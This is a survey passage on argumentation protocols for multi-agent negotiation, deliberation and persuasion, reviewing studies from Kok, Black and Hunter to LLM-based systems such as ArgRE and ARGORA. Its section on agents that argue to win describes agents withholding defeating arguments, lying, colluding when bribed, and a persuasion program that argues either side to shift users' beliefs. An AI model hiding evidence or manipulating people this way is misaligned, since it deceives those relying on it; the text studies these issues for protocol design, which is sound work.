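Olga has not shown that French cars are safe. Paul lost because he could not support one premise, but he retracted only two statements and is still committed to his claim that French cars are unsafe. If his unsupported argument counted, that claim would be justified given everything the two have said.

Van Veenen and Prakken prove that if a negotiation begins with a request and ends in acceptance, the accepted offer is consistent with the request and settles every issue in it. They also prove that the longest negotiation that ends with a given agreement is never longer than under the original protocol, and is sometimes shorter. Their proof relies on the fact that arguing can only make offers illegal, so it limits the number of offers but does not account for the effort spent on arguing.

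Arguing can add more moves than it saves. In a version without arguments, Olga offers the Peugeot, a Renault and an Audi, and Paul accepts the Audi at the seventh move. If she had asked for his reason and conceded as soon as he said that he did not want a French car, she would have skipped the Renault and saved two moves, but the question, claim, challenge, argument and concession would have added five. With a dozen French cars on offer, asking would have been quicker.

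The negotiation must end in acceptance or withdrawal if there are finitely many possible deals and every persuasion dialogue ends. But a persuasion dialogue can go on forever, because an agent can keep challenging premises. Van Veenen and Prakken regard this as desirable, since agents may get new information from databases or third parties during a dialogue.

### Choosing a joint plan

Agents in a negotiation can refuse an offer for their own reasons, whereas agents in a deliberation have already accepted a common goal and need an action that achieves it. Kok and colleagues adapt Prakken's persuasion framework to deliberation, allowing any number of agents and several proposals under discussion at once.

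Each proposal starts its own tree of replies. Other agents can reject it or ask why they should adopt it, and any agent can ask why it was rejected. An argument for a proposal must use the common goal as a premise and show that the action would achieve it, while an argument against must show that it would not. If the goal is to deliver the parcel by noon, P can argue that the bridge route gets it there in time, but not that P earns a commission on tolls.

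Agents speak in a fixed order, make at most one proposal per turn and end each turn with a "skip" move. The dialogue ends when the number of skips in a row is one more than the number of agents. Each proposal then has one of three statuses:

- It is justifiable if it is in, under rules much like those for persuasion.
- It is invalid if the agent that proposed it has dropped it.
- Otherwise it is defensible.

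Kok and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who want to find a restaurant where they will all enjoy the food.

| Proposal | What the agents say | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pizzeria | Agent 1 praises the pizza. Agent 2 says the toppings are dull and, when agent 3 asks why, adds that the menu never changes. | defensible |
| Bistro | Agent 2 praises the steaks and agent 3 the seafood. Agent 1 says that steak is no longer on the menu. | justifiable |
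| Pub | Agent 1 rejects it and nobody asks why. | defensible |

The bistro is still in because no agent has answered the argument about seafood. Agent 3 made that argument when the bistro was already in, so a strict relevance test would have excluded it. The example uses Prakken's weaker test instead.

Agent 1's refusal, given without a reason, was enough to keep the pub from being justifiable. If another agent had asked for a reason, agent 1 would have had to argue that the pub fails the common goal, and if it had not answered, the pub would have become justifiable.

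These statuses do not determine a winner. Agents can also state preferences, which nobody can challenge. Agent 1 prefers the pizzeria to the bistro and ranks the bistro level with the pub, agent 2 ranks the bistro first and the pizzeria last, and agent 3 prefers the bistro to the pub. Kok and colleagues leave the final choice to a vote, an authority or a formula that combines preferences and statuses, and the group may also choose nothing. Here the preferences alone do not decide between the pizzeria and the bistro, because agents 1 and 2 disagree and agent 3 has not compared them. A rule that breaks ties by status would choose the bistro.

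A proposal's status should not always override the agents' preferences. Status shows whether anyone has answered the objections to a proposal, but it is a poor guide to how much the agents want it. For example, a group could have one justifiable option that everyone finds mediocre and a defensible one that nearly everyone would enjoy.

### Going back to the desire behind a demand

Sometimes none of the proposals serves both sides. Kowalski and Toni described such a case in 1994, from a meeting about a new resources committee in their university department. The Director of Administration wanted only administrative officers on it, for efficiency. The Director of Research wanted elected members as well, for democracy. One turned out to be thinking of a committee that administers resources, and the other of one that makes policy about them. They agreed that the officers would administer resources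 and the existing committee of section heads would make policy.

*Formal reconciliatory dialogue based on shift from forward to backward deliberation* turns this into a protocol with two kinds of inference. A forward step goes from a desire to a means: if an agent wants y and x would bring about y, then x is desirable. A backward step goes from a desire to what may lie behind it: if an agent wants x and x would bring about y, then y may be desirable too. The committee dispute then runs as follows:

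1. Forward: electing the committee would make it democratic, which one director wants, but less efficient, which the other does not. The proposal fails.
2. Backward: the resources committee makes policy, and a democratic committee would make fair policy. Fair policy may therefore be the underlying desire.
3. Forward: the section heads represent the views of the whole department, so policy would also be fair if they made it. Giving them this task is desirable.
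4. Forward: a resources committee made up only of officers would be efficient, so that is desirable too.

The backward step is a guess and can be wrong. In the same example, a democratic committee would also make policy less effective, so the step suggests that the Director of Research wants ineffective policy. The definition of an underlying desire rules this out, because such a desire must give a reason for the original demand and no reason against any other desire on record. A wish for ineffective policy would be a reason against having an efficient committee. The new option must also serve the underlying desire without frustrating any other desire.

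The main theorem states that when no agent can add another question or reason to the dialogue, a proposal is justified exactly when it meets these conditions, given the facts the agents have put forward. The agents in the worked dialogues had to talk because neither could have derived the successful proposals from its own knowledge.

Agents cannot challenge facts under this protocol, and the result depends on which facts they mention. Nobody in the example says that a committee made up only of officers is undemocratic. If somebody did, the Director of Research's original desire for a democratic committee would count against the fourth step, and the solution would no longer be justified. The protocol has no move for withdrawing a desire, so the director could not say that democracy on this committee no longer matters once somebody else makes the policy.

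### Experiments with and without arguing

Karunatillake and colleagues tested whether arguing helps a whole society of agents. In their example, a student, Andy, refuses to write a journal paper for his supervisor, Ben. Asked why, Andy says he also owes Ben a conference paper, which he considers more important. Ben tells him that the journal paper matters more, and Andy agrees to write it. The apparent conflict of interest came partly from Andy's mistake about which obligation mattered more.

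The simulation had 30 agents, each with 20 to 30 tasks worth 1,000 pounds on average. Agents had varying skill at three types of work and paid one another to carry out tasks. Some roles obliged an agent to work for the holders of other roles or pay a penalty, which made that agent easier to hire. The experimenters hid between 0% and 100% of the information about who had which role. An agent unaware of an obligation paid too small a penalty or none at all, and an agent that expected more then discovered the conflict.

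Under the first strategy, agents claimed the penalty and took whatever they received. Under the second, they asked for the reason behind a low payment, compared it with their own information and corrected whichever was wrong. Agents never lied, and a built-in check showed which statements about roles were true.

Agents that argued and agents that did not performed equally well when they knew every role, because there was nothing to argue about, and when they knew none, because no agent noticed a broken obligation. When agents knew some of the roles, total earnings fell as more information was missing, but more slowly among agents that argued. When these agents started with 60% of the information, they ended with about 90%, while the others stayed at 60%. Arguing also reduced traffic. With half the information missing, negotiation messages fell from 335,424 to 294,322, and the arguments added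 only 0.2%.

Arguing helped less as resources grew. A role is a resource when it gives an agent a claim on somebody's work, and Karunatillake and colleagues raised the number of roles from 3 to 20. With many roles, an agent that did not know about one right could usually rely on another, so arguing improved earnings significantly only when 80% to 90% of the information was missing. Unsuccessful arguments also reduced the gain, although agents that argued still earned more when 80% of their disputes ended without a verdict.

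In two further strategies, agents asked why an offer was refused, either after the first rejection or after the last. They earned about as much as before, but they exchanged fewer messages when they asked after the last rejection than when they argued only about penalties, and the fewest when they asked after the first. By asking early, an agent learns either that the other lacks the skill or what price it would accept, so the two avoid a series of hopeless offers. Much of this reduction in messages depends on sellers honestly stating their lowest price, which Pasquier and colleagues say negotiators are reluctant to do.

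When agents kept quiet about roles that would leave them worse off, the society earned slightly less and exchanged more messages. The experiment measured only the society's total earnings, so it does not show whether secrecy benefited individual agents. The largest improvement, which correcting beliefs could not have achieved, came from letting agents trade a right they did not need for a stronger claim elsewhere. The share of tasks completed rose from 61.5% to 69.4% when they could trade only rights for the same time slot, and to 71.9% when they could trade rights to later, less valuable work.

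In later experiments, Pasquier and colleagues found that agents did better when they could discuss their underlying goals than when they could only make concessions. *On the benefits of argumentation schemes in deliberative dialogues* (2012) reports that, when agents made joint plans, arguments based on suitable patterns of reasoning helped them share information about conflicting plans, goals and norms, and resolve those conflicts more effectively.

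Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, simulated two agents with a common goal but different rankings of values. They compared dialogues in which the agents exchanged arguments with a method in which each agent only listed the actions it found acceptable, and the outcome was any action on both lists. Over 1.8 million runs, the method without arguments failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of the dialogues with arguments ended in agreement. The method without arguments produced a better outcome in fewer than 3% of runs.

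The two methods usually did equally well when there were only two actions to choose from, and arguing took more computation. When the agents between them held more than about 80% of all possible arguments, an action they agreed on was likely to be one that neither would have accepted if it had known every argument. Black and Bentley acknowledge that their random scenarios, in which arguments against an action are as common as arguments for it, may not resemble real disputes.

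Their comparison also favored the agents that argued, because the agents without arguments exchanged no information at all. Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benfits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, used a tougher comparison. They ran their deliberation model on 1,000 generated scenarios and measured the agents' total utility from the outcome. Agents that argued reached a utility of about 10 in about 26 moves. Agents that could only propose and reject reached about 5 in about 14 moves, largely because they often rejected every proposal and ended with no decision.

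A third group proposed every option its members knew, never rejected any, and did about as well as the agents that argued. So in this experiment, much of the benefit of arguing may have come from keeping options available that a bare refusal would have removed. Kok and colleagues say that arguing still suits self-interested agents, which have no reason to stop rejecting proposals they dislike, and that it leaves a record of which proposals were clearly wrong.

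## Agents that argue to win

In the bridge example, O knew that the city had renewed the closure notice and said so because it helped O's case. Suppose instead that only P knows about the renewal. P has arguments a, c and d, and O has a and b. P wants the agents to accept a, perhaps because it earns a share of the toll. If P keeps quiet about d, the exchange stops after c and the agents agree to use the bridge, although a is out in the joint framework. Every move was legal and O reasoned correctly. The soundness theorems do not rule out this outcome, because they cover only what the agents have said.

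In everyday terms P has lied, since it said that the notice had expired while knowing otherwise. In most of the models below, this counts as hiding. These models treat arguments as indivisible units, and an agent lies when it puts forward an argument it does not have. P does have argument c and has only withheld the argument that defeats c.

### A game with private arguments

*Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) models such disputes as a game between two players. Some arguments are public from the start, and each player also has private arguments that the other cannot see. On its turn, a player must give the topic the status it wants by disclosing one or more of its private arguments. A player that cannot do this loses. A strategy specifies what to disclose in every situation that can arise. P's strategy in the changed example is to answer b with c and never disclose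 d.

An agent can gain by withholding even a true argument that supports its side, because the other player can build on it. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a prosecutor says that the accused's ID card was near the scene of a murder. The accused replies that the card was stolen. When the prosecutor adds that nobody else was near the scene, the accused claims to have been at facility A at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the alibi contradicts the claim of theft. The prosecutor could not have made this point before the accused mentioned the facility.

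Choosing which arguments to disclose is also computationally hard. A player with n private arguments has 2ⁿ sets to choose from. Governatori and colleagues show that deciding whether any of these sets is a legal move is NP-complete under grounded semantics, even if a program can quickly check what follows from a given set.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a dispute. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause has three conditions and is satisfied if at least one holds. For each variable x, the player privately holds one rule that concludes "x" and another that concludes "not x". Under the public rules, a clause holds if one of its conditions does, and the topic holds if all the clauses do. Playing one rule of a pair fixes the variable's value, while playing both proves neither conclusion.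 The player can therefore establish the topic exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Other aims can make the problem harder. If the player needs its argument to be in every preferred extension, the problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, two levels above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

These results concern only the next move. To be sure of winning, a player needs a reply to everything the opponent might say, so it has to know the opponent's private arguments. Even if it has stolen them, deciding whether it has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP and the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Governatori and colleagues see this as a deterrent, because using the stolen information is harder than playing honestly. The deterrent is weak because the results describe the worst case,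 and some strategic moves, such as P keeping quiet about d, need no calculation.

### Guessing what the other side knows

P's silence works only if O does not know d, so an agent that argues to win needs some idea of what the other knows. Without one, it can lose because of its own argument. Devereux and Reed, in *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue*, give an example in which an opponent rejects a proposal because of an objection u. The opponent also knows a second objection to the proposal, v, but rejects v because of w. The proponent knows that v counts against u and uses it. The opponent answers with w, the proponent defeats w, and the opponent now accepts v, which gives it a new reason to refuse the proposal. The proponent had another argument against u that would have won.

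The proponent could have avoided this by asking what the opponent had against the proposal, which the game allows. Devereux and Reed also define the smallest set of facts about the opponent's knowledge that a proponent needs to work out whether and how persuasion is possible. Knowing every attack the opponent recognises is always enough, but the proponent may need less.

An agent that cannot ask has to guess and then revise its guess. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, study a persuader that keeps a list of positions the listener might hold, each of them a set of beliefs. It announces its own beliefs one at a time in a fixed order. The listener believes everything it hears and says truthfully whether it is convinced. They compare three designs:

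- An exhaustive persuader ignores the list and stops only when the listener is convinced or it has nothing left to say.
- A basic persuader adds each belief it announces to every position on the list. It gives up when its remaining beliefs could not win over a listener in any of those positions.
- A smart persuader does the same, but it also deletes any position from which the listener should already have been convinced.

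If the listener's true position is on the initial list, the exhaustive, basic and smart persuaders succeed in the same cases, and updating the list only shortens dialogues that would fail anyway. If that position is missing, an exhaustive persuader convinces every listener that a basic one would, and sometimes others that the basic one gives up on. The same is true of a basic persuader compared with a smart one.

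One of their examples, which uses numbers for beliefs, shows how this happens. The listener holds 1 and 2. Only the sets {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3} would convince it, because extra information can cancel a conclusion. The persuader holds all five beliefs and plans to announce 1, then 5, then the rest.

| Event | Smart persuader's list |
|---|---|
| start | {2, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} |
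| the persuader announces 1 | {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3} |
| the listener is not convinced | {1, 3} |

The smart persuader gives up because nothing it could add to {1, 3} gives a convincing set. A basic persuader keeps all three positions, announces 5 and succeeds. The smart persuader reasons validly from a bad list, and so deletes the two positions closest to the truth.

So updating is safe when the list includes the correct position, but the persuader usually cannot check whether it does. The only clear sign that it doesn't is an empty list, since updating never deletes a correct position. By Black and Hunter's definitions, a smart persuader gives up when its list is empty, although it has learned only that the list was wrong. It would do better to keep talking. Exhaustive persuasion also has a drawback for an agent with something to hide, because an exhaustive P would eventually announce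 d if O stayed unconvinced.

### Modelling what a listener believes and cares about

People do not accept exactly the arguments that a semantics marks as acceptable, so a program that wants to persuade them needs a different kind of model. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2023), in *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, model a listener's beliefs and concerns. For example, one student may refuse to give up smoking for fear of losing weight and another for fear of gaining it, so an adviser has to guess which belief to address. Concerns are the things that matter to the listener. If a hospital fundraiser outside a university stops someone who is probably a professor, mentioning the hospital's research funding would work better than mentioning the hearing equipment it buys.

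Their system argues about the £9,000 annual tuition fee at universities in the UK. Users first rate their view on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 not allowed, and the system argues for the opposite side. It draws on two graphs, of 106 and 119 arguments, that the researchers wrote by hand. Users reply by choosing counterarguments from a menu, and can also say they agree or that their objection is not listed.

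The model's data came from other people. For each argument, 80 people rated how strongly they believed it, and at least 40 chose the concerns it touched on, such as student finances, education or fairness. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and took a short personality test. Hadoux and colleagues used their answers to train decision trees that predict which of two concerns a new user will care about more.

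The system chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many ways the dialogue could continue. Each simulation follows a promising line through the moves explored so far, extends it by one step, plays out the rest of the dialogue and credits the final score to the moves that led there. To simulate the user, the system draws beliefs from the survey data and assumes that the user raises some or all of the counterarguments they believe, starting with those that best fit their beliefs and concerns. After 1,000 simulations, the system plays the move with the best score. Choosing a move this way took between half a second and five seconds.

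The score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how well the system's arguments match the user's likely concerns, and the other is the user's predicted final belief in the system's goal. If these are 0.75 and 0.8, the score is 0.6.

The baseline system used the same graphs and rules but chose its replies at random. The table compares the two systems. A dialogue counts as answered if the system countered all the user's arguments and the user never said that their objection was missing.

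| | Strategic system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average shift towards the system's goal | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Users who moved towards the goal | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Users who did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Users who moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Answered dialogues | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Average shift in answered dialogues | 0.165 | 0.203 |

The shift was statistically significant for the strategic system but not for the random one, and Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring arguments to the listener helps. The evidence for this is thin, because a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The average shifts were only 0.023 apart on a scale six points long, and the two groups' final beliefs did not differ significantly.

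The last row fits theories of argument least well. Under Dung's semantics, the user in an answered dialogue should accept the system's goal, but the average user barely moved, and the random system moved its users further. Hadoux and colleagues call the gains modest. They also note that they did not test systems that model only beliefs or only concerns, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

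The score does not depend on whether the goal is right. The same program argued for abolishing the fees with people who supported them, and for keeping the fees with people who did not. After its first reply, it could also leave objections unanswered if that raised the score.

### Rules that make disclosure the best strategy

In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies this idea to arguments. In its mechanism, all the agents submit arguments at the same time, and a program computes the grounded extension of everything submitted. The mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can do better than by submitting every argument it knows, whatever the others do.

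Rahwan and Larson assume that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. In the changed bridge example, P gets one argument accepted (d) if it submits everything and two (a and c) if it hides d. The mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own arguments. An argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. P violates this condition because d attacks c and a path of three attacks leads from d to a.

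In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé replace this unusual assumption about what agents want. They assume that each agent has one focal argument that it wants accepted, as P does with a. Full disclosure is then the best strategy for every agent if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument. This is because a new argument can remove another from the grounded extension only if a path of odd length leads from the new one to the old one. An agent with no such argument loses nothing by disclosing more.

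Rahwan and Larson also say that their condition is necessary, but their proof covers only one graph in which it fails. An example from the later paper refutes the general claim. In a parcel version of it, P holds a, d and a traffic-camera picture that defeats b; O holds b; and a third agent holds c. As before, d indirectly defeats a, but the picture prevents b from being accepted, whatever else anyone discloses. If P submits all its arguments, they are all accepted, so it has no reason to hide d.

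If agents can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues also require that no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends its focal argument. For example, if P did not have c, it would have a motive to invent c.

The conditions suit agents whose knowledge all supports one side. An agent that has looked into a question thoroughly will often know something against its own side, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Such an agent does not necessarily gain by hiding what it knows, as the traffic camera shows, but a designer who wants to rule out any gain from hiding has to know which arguments each agent holds. Governatori and colleagues also conclude that honesty is the best policy only in very restricted circumstances. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same question for preferred semantics in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

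Another evaluation rule can remove the incentive to hide arguments. Under naive semantics, every maximal conflict-free set is an extension. In the bridge example, the extensions are {a, c} and {b} if P hides d, and {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d} if P discloses it. In both cases a is in some extensions but not all of them, so P gains nothing by hiding d. The drawback is that O gains nothing by disclosing d either, because evidence that the bridge is closed no longer affects the status of a.

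### What a protocol designer can do

**Commitments.** A commitment store records P's statement that the notice has expired, so anyone who learns of the renewal can confront P with it. The store does not record what P never said. O can fill that gap by asking whether the city has renewed the notice, but only if O thinks to ask. A false "no" from P then goes on the record, but if the protocol lets agents say that they do not know, as Devereux and Reed's does, P can give that answer instead.

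A protocol could put the burden of proof on any agent that claims the notice has expired, requiring it to show that nobody has renewed it. P could not do this without inventing evidence. An honest agent that did not know whether anyone had renewed the notice could not do it either, so the parcel might take a detour around an open bridge.

The burden can also decide a dispute regardless of the facts. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, adapted here to the parcel, P argues for the bridge because it is the shortest route. O can answer that the toll is high, which is as strong as P's argument, or that there is a closure notice, which is stronger. P has a permit to cross during closures, when the lack of other traffic would make the bridge the best choice. This argument outweighs the notice, but P cannot use it until somebody establishes that there is a closure.

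If O has to prove that the parcel should not use the bridge, the toll produces only a tie, so O has to mention the notice. P then produces the permit and wins. If O only has to prevent P from proving its case, the toll is enough for O to win.

Rahwan and Larson assume that a verifier can check whether an agent really has an argument, and that the mechanism expels any agent caught inventing one. This deters agents from inventing arguments but not from hiding them, which Rahwan and Larson call "almost impossible to detect in practice". To punish P, somebody would have to show that P knew about the renewal at the time.

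Governatori and colleagues consider audits, partly because an agent that argues on somebody's behalf may take a bribe to lose. In the original example, O knows d. If O also knows e, that the report of the renewal was a mistake, a loyal O plays b, answers c with d, and wins. A bribed O plays b and e together, which makes d useless when P plays c. An auditor can detect this from the public record by applying the standard that no player may disclose more than it needs to.

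The audit protects O's client but does not ensure a correct answer. In the joint framework, e defeats d, so c is in, b is out and the parcel should go over the bridge. Only the bribed agent's play, not the loyal agent's, led to that answer.

Another standard requires players to move whenever they can, but the auditor must see their private arguments to check this. Governatori and colleagues also show that no set of fair standards exposes all collusion. Sometimes a player has two possible replies, one that wins and one that loses, and a rule against either could make an honest player lose.

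**Arguments from third parties.** A protocol can let an outside source contribute, such as the city's register of notices. If the register shows the renewal, P gains nothing by staying silent about it. The source needs to be complete and have no stake in the result, since otherwise it may also leave out relevant facts. The register doesn't help if the city has not yet published the renewal and only P knows about it.

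## Protocols for agents built on language models

Agents built on language models write ordinary text, which a program has to turn into arguments and attacks before it can apply any semantics. Models of strategic disclosure don't need this step, because in them an argument is a unit that an agent either has or lacks. Suppose P writes that the bridge is the shortest way (a), O answers that it is shut (b), P replies that the closure notice ran out last week (c), and O adds, "They renewed it this morning." If the program takes "it" to mean the notice, the program records an attack on c, and a is out. If the program takes "it" to mean the bridge, it may read the message as news of finished repairs and record an attack on b. Then b is out, a is in, and the parcel goes to a closed bridge, although the program evaluated its graph correctly.

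### From text to verdict

Systems of this kind work in five steps:

1. Extract the arguments by marking the pieces of text that serve as claims or reasons.
2. Decide which of them are related, and whether each relation is an attack or a support.
3. Enforce the protocol by checking that each message is a legal reply and updating the commitment stores.
4. Evaluate the graph with a solver, a program that computes extensions or strengths.
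5. Report which arguments stand and which attacks they survived.

The first two steps are called argument mining, one of the tasks on which *ArgBench* (2026) tests language models. A model often does part of the third step too, leaving only the fourth exact. In one version of the debating platform built by Robinson and colleagues, one model call works out which replies the protocol allows, others draft them, and another picks the most persuasive.

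The solver may also find no winner. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a system in which three perspectives on an agent's memories propose answers to a query and attack one another's proposals. Over four queries, the model produced zero, two, three and six attacks. With six attacks, the maximum for three arguments, each argument attacks both of the others, so the grounded extension is empty and the program can report only a conflict.

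Errors in extracting argument components carry over into finding the relations between them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) compares a system that receives the correct components with one that has to extract them from raw text. With extraction, a score for finding relations fell from 51.5 to 20.8 out of 100 on one data set and from 22.9 to 0.4 on another. A protocol can avoid much of this difficulty by making agents label their own messages as proposals, objections or revisions.

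### ArgRE, a system for negotiating requirements

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels in a system that negotiates software requirements, the statements of what a program must do. Five agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, read the same project description. Each writes requirements from one point of view: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethics and regulation.

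To find conflicts, a program then turns each requirement into a vector that represents its meaning and flags pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.85. A model classifies each flagged pair as redundant, competing for a limited resource, or logically incompatible. Similar wording is a good sign that two requirements concern the same subject, but requirements could conflict without sharing any vocabulary. For example, a rule about encrypting sensor data could compete with a time limit for the same processor.

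Agents in conflict debate in pairs for up to three rounds. One proposes a requirement, the other criticises it, and a coordinating agent uses the criticism to produce a revised version. Another model call then reads the log and extracts proposals, critiques and refinements. Three fixed rules supply the attacks:

- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces.
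- A refinement attacks the critique it resolves.

In the main example, the safety agent of a driverless car requests 500 milliseconds to cross-check the sensors, while the efficiency agent has a 30-millisecond planning cycle. The last three columns of the table show grounded labels for the attacks as Cheng and colleagues list them and for two variations.

| Argument | Attacked by | As listed | If 5 also attacks 1 | If 6 does not attack 2 |
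|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety proposes 500 ms | 2, 3 | in | out | out |
| 2. Efficiency objects that the limit is 30 ms | 3, 6 | out | out | in |
| 3. Safety offers a fast check within 30 ms and a thorough one within 500 ms for anomalies | 4, 5 | out | out | out |
| 4. Efficiency demands that the thorough check run in the background, with a fallback | 5 | out | out | out |
| 5. Safety revises the design to meet these demands | none | in | in | in |
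| 6. Efficiency accepts the design | none | in | in | in |

Under the listed attacks, the original 500-millisecond requirement (1) is reinstated because both arguments attacking it are defeated. The agents settled one objection, and a later version replaced the other. The paper's text therefore accepts 1, 5 and 6, but the caption of its graph lists only 5 and 6. Cheng and colleagues defend keeping 1 as a record of the original intent, and a later stage merges it into 5, but the accepted set contains a requirement that both agents had abandoned.

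One attack in either direction would remove it. The second rule arguably requires 5 to attack 1, since 5 replaces all the safety agent's earlier proposals. By contrast, the attack from 6 on 2 is included although none of the three rules produces it. Cheng and colleagues call it a semantic attack, but their model identifies semantic attacks only between different debates.

That search between debates compares the surviving requirements and adds an attack if the model assigns a conflict a confidence of at least 0.85. It added no attacks in the main experiments at this threshold, but at 0.50 it added 18 in the driverless-car project and 9 in a bookkeeping project. The number of conflicts in the graph therefore depends heavily on the threshold the designer chooses.

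### Arbitrating circular conflicts

When agents debated in pairs, the resulting graphs had no cycles, so grounded and preferred semantics agreed. To create harder cases, Cheng and colleagues added a round of arbitration. If requirements from different debates draw on the same limited resource, the two agents that proposed them criticise each other's requirement once. The two critiques become mutual attacks, like those between A and B in the three-argument example.

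Grounded semantics then accepts neither requirement and leaves the conflict for a person to settle. Preferred semantics offers several extensions, and the program picks the one whose arguments have the highest total priority. In four of the five test projects, all priorities were equal, so the rule picked the largest extension. In the driverless-car project, the rule chose a fast sensor check over a limit on power use. Cheng and colleagues say this is because efficiency ranks above energy, but they report equal weights for the two.

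Across the projects, arbitration reduced the average grounded extension from 12.4 arguments to 9.6, while the preferred extension grew to 13.4. The accepted requirements covered 78.3% of the applicable regulatory clauses under grounded semantics and 86.2% under preferred semantics. Higher coverage is not necessarily better here, because some of the extra requirements were accepted by using weights, rather than an argument, to break a tie.

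### What ArgRE gained from argumentation

The evaluation covered the driverless car, a cash machine, a library, an attendance system and a bookkeeping program, with three runs each. It compared ArgRE with two other multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of ArgRE that merges requirements by priority and uses no argument graph.

| Measure | MARE | iReDev | ArgRE without argumentation | ArgRE, grounded |
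|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final to initial requirements | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Regulatory clauses covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Verifiability, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.96 | 4.70 |
| Feasibility, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 | 4.60 |

ArgRE's lead over MARE and iReDev comes from parts of its design other than argumentation, because the version without argumentation did at least as well on every measure. Argumentation also raised the average running time from 55 to 140 seconds. The drop in regulatory coverage was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), but it was large, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of it to the graph rejecting versions that later ones replaced.

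The gap may also arise because the parser misses some refinements. When it misses one, the critique that the refinement answered still stands and the requirement drops out. Cheng and colleagues report that about 85% of the attacks were critiques of proposals and only 6% were refinements answering a critique. The average graph had 9.2 attacks, which makes about eight critiques and fewer than one recorded answer. Cheng and colleagues expect better extraction to narrow the gap.

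The claimed benefit is a justification that an auditor can follow. Three raters scored the justifications of 21 requirements at 4.32 out of 5 with argumentation and 3.07 without. But the raters saw the graph and history of each requirement with argumentation and only a list of final requirements without it, so the result mostly shows that some explanation is better than none. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another. A complete history, from first proposal to accepted version, existed for 40.9% of accepted requirements on average, but for only 19.0% in the driverless-car project, where a safety auditor would need it most.

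### Comparisons with debate and voting

ArgRE's evaluation did not include plain debate or voting as baselines. Voting is the harder of the two to beat, because taking the most common answer from several models already improves accuracy. According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), voting accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% without any discussion. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a similar finding by Choi and colleagues, who saw no significant difference between debating and answering independently when both used the same method to combine answers.

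Three systems that score argument graphs with DF-QuAD provide such comparisons. In the first, *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small models each independently write a tree of arguments for and against a claim. A program merges the trees, GPT-4o mini gives each argument a base score, and the claim counts as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. Each data set has 500 claims.

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step inference | Medicine |
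|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Graph, claim's base score fixed at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Graph, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The second row uses trees one level deep, and the last row uses trees two levels deep. Most of the improvement between these rows comes from letting GPT-4o mini judge the claim itself. Adding the arguments raises the score of the model's own answer by a few points on two data sets and lowers it on the third.

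Ng and colleagues also compared their graphs with debates in which two small models argued opposite sides for three rounds and GPT-4o mini decided. The deeper graphs beat the best arrangement of the debate in six of nine combinations of models and data sets. The graphs' accuracy also varied less. With Llama and Phi on common misconceptions, debate accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% depending on which model opened and which defended the claim, while the graphs scored about 82%. However, GPT-4o mini had to read about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim for the deeper graphs, compared with about 500 for a debate.

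The second system, described in *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses three copies of GPT-4o mini as experts. Each gives an answer, the others support or attack it, and a program builds one graph per answer and picks the strongest answer. A separate judge that cannot see the graphs may overrule the choice. The system beat the better of two majority votes on five of seven question sets, by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points. It fell just behind on medical questions (81.6% against 82.2%) and graduate-level science (45.5% against 45.9%). Each vote used three answers to match the number of experts, but the system used more computation because the experts and their coordinator also generate and score supporting arguments. Jin and colleagues did not compare it with plain debate.

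In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) test how well the third system predicts the outcomes of human disputes from transcripts, including online debates, Supreme Court cases and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. Each simulated agent plays one speaker and argues from that speaker's statements. The root claim's base score comes from a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The graphs in these tests are two levels deep.

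| Method | Accuracy on 2,186 cases |
|---|---|
| Vote among the simulated speakers | 71.82% |
| One model answering directly | 74.38% |
| Graph, with the root's base score fixed at 0.5 | 74.75% |
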